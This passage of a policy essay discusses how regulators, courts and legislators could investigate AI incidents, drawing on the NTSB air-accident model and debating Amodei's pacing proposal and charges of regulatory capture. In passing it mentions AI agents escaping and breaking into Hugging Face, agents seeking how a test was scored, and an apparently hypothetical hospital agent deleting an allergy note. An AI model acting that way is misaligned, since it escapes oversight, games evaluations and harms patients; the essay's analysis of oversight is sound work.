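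Next, the regulator should require the company to hand over the records behind its report. From Tarn's incident summary alone, a regulator can't identify the escapes that its engineers logged as configuration errors. Somebody has to read the records, so a small office might demand everything from the week of the incident and only a random sample from the rest of the year.

The regulator should then make its own findings and identify any facts it has taken from someone else without checking. Two official accounts may rely on the same source. *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) recounts how the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates air accidents, issued a report on an experimental plane crash in Arizona without visiting the site. An inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later testified that the report appeared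 to rely on his investigation. Independent findings take longer, and the company can challenge them in court, so a regulator with few staff may have to save them for serious cases or cases where the law is unclear.

If the regulator settles, it should try to include agreed facts, so that later claimants don't have to start from scratch. Insisting on a full confession could prevent a settlement, but Tarn might agree that it discovered the forged entries on 1 March and reported them on 25 March, without conceding that the report was late.

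### Whether a control worked

A judge should ask both whether a safety control existed and whether it worked. In the case of the patient whose allergy note Tarn's agent deleted, Tarn's release committee and auditor's certificate are not enough to show that its controls worked. The judge should also ask whether the committee saw the trials in which the agent lost notes, whether it had the power to stop the release, and what it did.

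This makes cases slower and more expensive, including for careful companies that would otherwise win early. A judge can limit the burden by first ordering only the records of one control over a short period. If Tarn can't show that its committee ever discussed the lost notes, there may be little need to examine the other forty meetings.

### Clauses for legislators

Laws that require companies to assess themselves or hire auditors can include three kinds of clause to stop the results from replacing a regulator's or court's decision.

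| Clause | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves enforcement: filing a report or passing an audit does not limit the state's powers or duties under other laws | A company arguing that its report closed the case | Officials never opening a case |
| Denies endorsement: registering an auditor or receiving a report is not state approval | Advertising a product as "state-approved" | Advertising the auditor's praise |
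| Limits evidentiary weight: an audit is relevant but not conclusive | A certificate ending a lawsuit by itself | A jury trusting the certificate too much |

California's SB 813 includes versions of the last two. The clause that reserves enforcement is probably the most important, because without it a company could argue that the legislature meant the audit to replace other duties. The clause leaves the company with less certainty, since it can meet every requirement of the audit law and still face a lawsuit.

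A stricter version of the evidence clause would keep the report out of court altogether. That would stop a company from impressing a jury with a favourable report, but also stop an injured person from using a critical one. Aviation law has had this kind of rule for nearly a century.

### How air accident investigators separate cause from fault

The Department of Commerce began investigating American air crashes in 1926. It published a few full reports, naming the airlines and the probable causes, but stopped when the industry objected. Officials worried that passengers would use the reports to sue airlines and manufacturers, possibly driving some out of business. The department also couldn't compel anyone to testify, and feared that pilots would stop talking to investigators if it published what they said.

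In 1931 a plane crash killed Knute Rockne, Notre Dame's football coach. Under public pressure, investigators issued a series of conflicting explanations, then retracted them after discovering a mechanical defect in every Fokker F-10A. The department took the planes out of passenger service but didn't tell the public why.

Congress ended the secrecy in 1934 by requiring the department to publish a report on the probable cause of every fatal crash. It also gave the department the power to subpoena witnesses and evidence. In exchange, it barred anyone from using the department's reports in court.

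NTSB accident investigations have "no adverse parties" and do not determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame", according to the regulation in FindLaw's *§ 49.831.4 Nature of investigation*. The board may invite an airline or manufacturer to lend technical staff who know the aircraft well, but it excludes lawyers, insurers and people pursuing claims. The NTSB calls taking part a privilege that "confers no rights", and it does its own analysis of the facts. The FAA investigates separately to see whether anyone broke aviation rules, and courts decide who must pay.

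By statute, no part of a board report may be "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". Since the 1960s, however, courts have generally admitted the board's factual reports and excluded only its conclusions about probable cause. A jury might therefore learn from the board that a bolt was missing, but not that the board thought this caused the crash.

*Knous v. United States* shows why the separation matters. A small plane crashed in bad weather in Mississippi, killing the pilot and his wife. The board concluded that the pilot had caused the crash by flying on into the weather, and that an air traffic controller had contributed by not telling him about the precipitation. The plaintiffs sued the government and quoted this finding. When the government objected, they offered to remove the board's name and leave the rest. The judge refused, writing that "passive voice may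 obscure who made the determination" but didn't change where it came from. (Companies use the same trick when they write that "it has been established" that they acted properly.)

After a trial, the court found that the controller had acted reasonably by passing on three other pilots' weather reports, and that the government was not at fault. The two decisions are compatible because the board was looking for anything that might have prevented the crash, while the court had to decide whether the controller had been careless. If the board's conclusion had settled the lawsuit, the government would probably have lost.

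The system has weaknesses. Rosa, who litigates aviation cases for the Justice Department, complains that the board's backlog can delay lawsuits for a long time while the parties wait for data or wreckage. The rule also depends on lawyers to invoke it. In a Mississippi pipeline case, neither side did, and the court excluded an expert for disagreeing with the board about the cause.

The format of the reports also causes problems. By 2018 the board was combining facts and conclusions in a single document for many accidents, and a federal court in Louisiana struck one of these documents from the record, including its factual pages. A legislature that copies the rule for AI should require separate documents for facts and conclusions.

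### Whether the air accident model suits AI

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal AI investigator modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they wrote that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the break-in had OpenAI's consent.

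California has since used its subpoena power and sued, but the United States still has no body like the one they want. The federal government's AI testing centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The pre-release checks the president ordered in June are also voluntary and give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, as aicentral explains in *Free to Build*.

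Other authorities have compulsory powers but also have reasons to assign blame. State attorneys general investigate to decide whether to sue, and the European Commission can fine the developers it questions. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of technology companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those committees will have subpoena power, but politicians will run them.

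The air accident approach would suit AI in some ways. A flaw in one copy of an AI model probably exists in every other copy, as the Fokker's defect did in every plane of its type, so other users need to know the cause quickly. Investigators would also need the developer's engineers to explain the system, and those engineers might speak more freely without company lawyers in the room.

A plane crash is hard to hide, but a developer may be the only one who knows that its agents escaped. An AI investigator would therefore depend on a much broader duty to report escapes than the one in California's SB 53. Arnold and Llerena want investigations to open only on "clear triggers", which would protect companies from speculative investigations but could also exclude the near misses that give the best warning.

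An air crash usually involves several companies, such as an airline, an aircraft manufacturer and an engine manufacturer, each with the knowledge to challenge the others, but an AI developer may have built the model, the test environment and the monitoring itself. The investigator could invite the victim of a break-in and an evaluator like METR to take part, but neither would know the developer's systems as well as the developer does.

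Facts are also harder to separate from conclusions for AI. A missing bolt is a fact, but METR's view that most of the agents wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test is an interpretation of the agents' records. If a court excluded that interpretation, an injured person would have to pay an expert to interpret the records of more than a thousand agents again.

The biggest danger is that a legislature might copy only half of the 1934 compromise, keeping companies' incident reports out of court without creating an investigator that could compel evidence. Developers would then gain protection while the public got little in return.

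Even the full compromise might not make companies completely candid. The aviation rule covers suits for damages, so a similar AI rule might not stop an attorney general from using the report to seek a penalty. Legislators could extend the rule to penalties, but then they would need a separate enforcement agency to gather its own evidence, as the FAA does.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

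On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that would let the government intervene earlier than an accident investigator, who arrives after something has gone wrong (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants development to slow down enough to be safe.

Under the proposal described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, and again before release. A government body, or outsiders it had authorised, would test the models and audit the companies. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Officials could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable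 risk or its safeguards didn't match its abilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

This would keep assessments and public decisions apart in one important respect, because companies and evaluators would supply evidence and officials would decide whether to block a model. But a company could easily treat not being blocked as approval. If officials tested Tarn's hospital agent and let Tarn release it, Tarn would probably tell the jury so in the patient's lawsuit.

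Amodei writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Congress would need to put that in the statute so that federal testing doesn't shield developers from lawsuits as federal review shielded the device manufacturer in *Riegel*. A clause stating that federal testing is not an endorsement would also help.

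The blogger thezvi supports the proposal but doubts that audits and risk reports will have "teeth", because a company that ignores the spirit of the rules can still produce the paperwork. He also thinks developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, objects that the plan is "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they regulate. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that testing, audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei does run one of the companies best able to pay these costs.

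The cost argument is strong against a law that covers every developer, but much weaker against one limited to the largest. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require ongoing assessment by licensed outside organisations only for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, according to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. That would spare small companies the expense, but legislators can't do so and also fully satisfy safety advocates, who, VandeHei and Allen note, also worry about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and strip of safeguards.

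Capture could also happen through the assessors. If only a few organisations obtain licences, they could delay a new developer for months, and they would depend on a handful of very large customers. The bill would require a government watchdog to examine the market every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory review by the government, which would avoid delays caused by a shortage of private assessors but might create delays of its own.

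In September, Sacks raised two objections that bear more directly on who makes the findings. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told the companies to stop pretending that they needed an approval process "that supersedes product liability", and to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Amodei's November essay answers the first objection, at least in principle, and he and Sacks now seem to agree that liability should remain. The second objection is a good reason to make evaluators disclose their ties to every developer, including competitors of the one they are examining.

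Sacks argued that the threat of liability already gives companies a strong reason to be careful, and that they can slow down without anyone's permission. But liability works only if injured people can find out what happened, and after an AI incident the developer has most of the evidence. A public investigator would help them find out. Sacks's point about fixed costs hardly applies to such an investigator, because a small company would pay little unless it had a serious incident.
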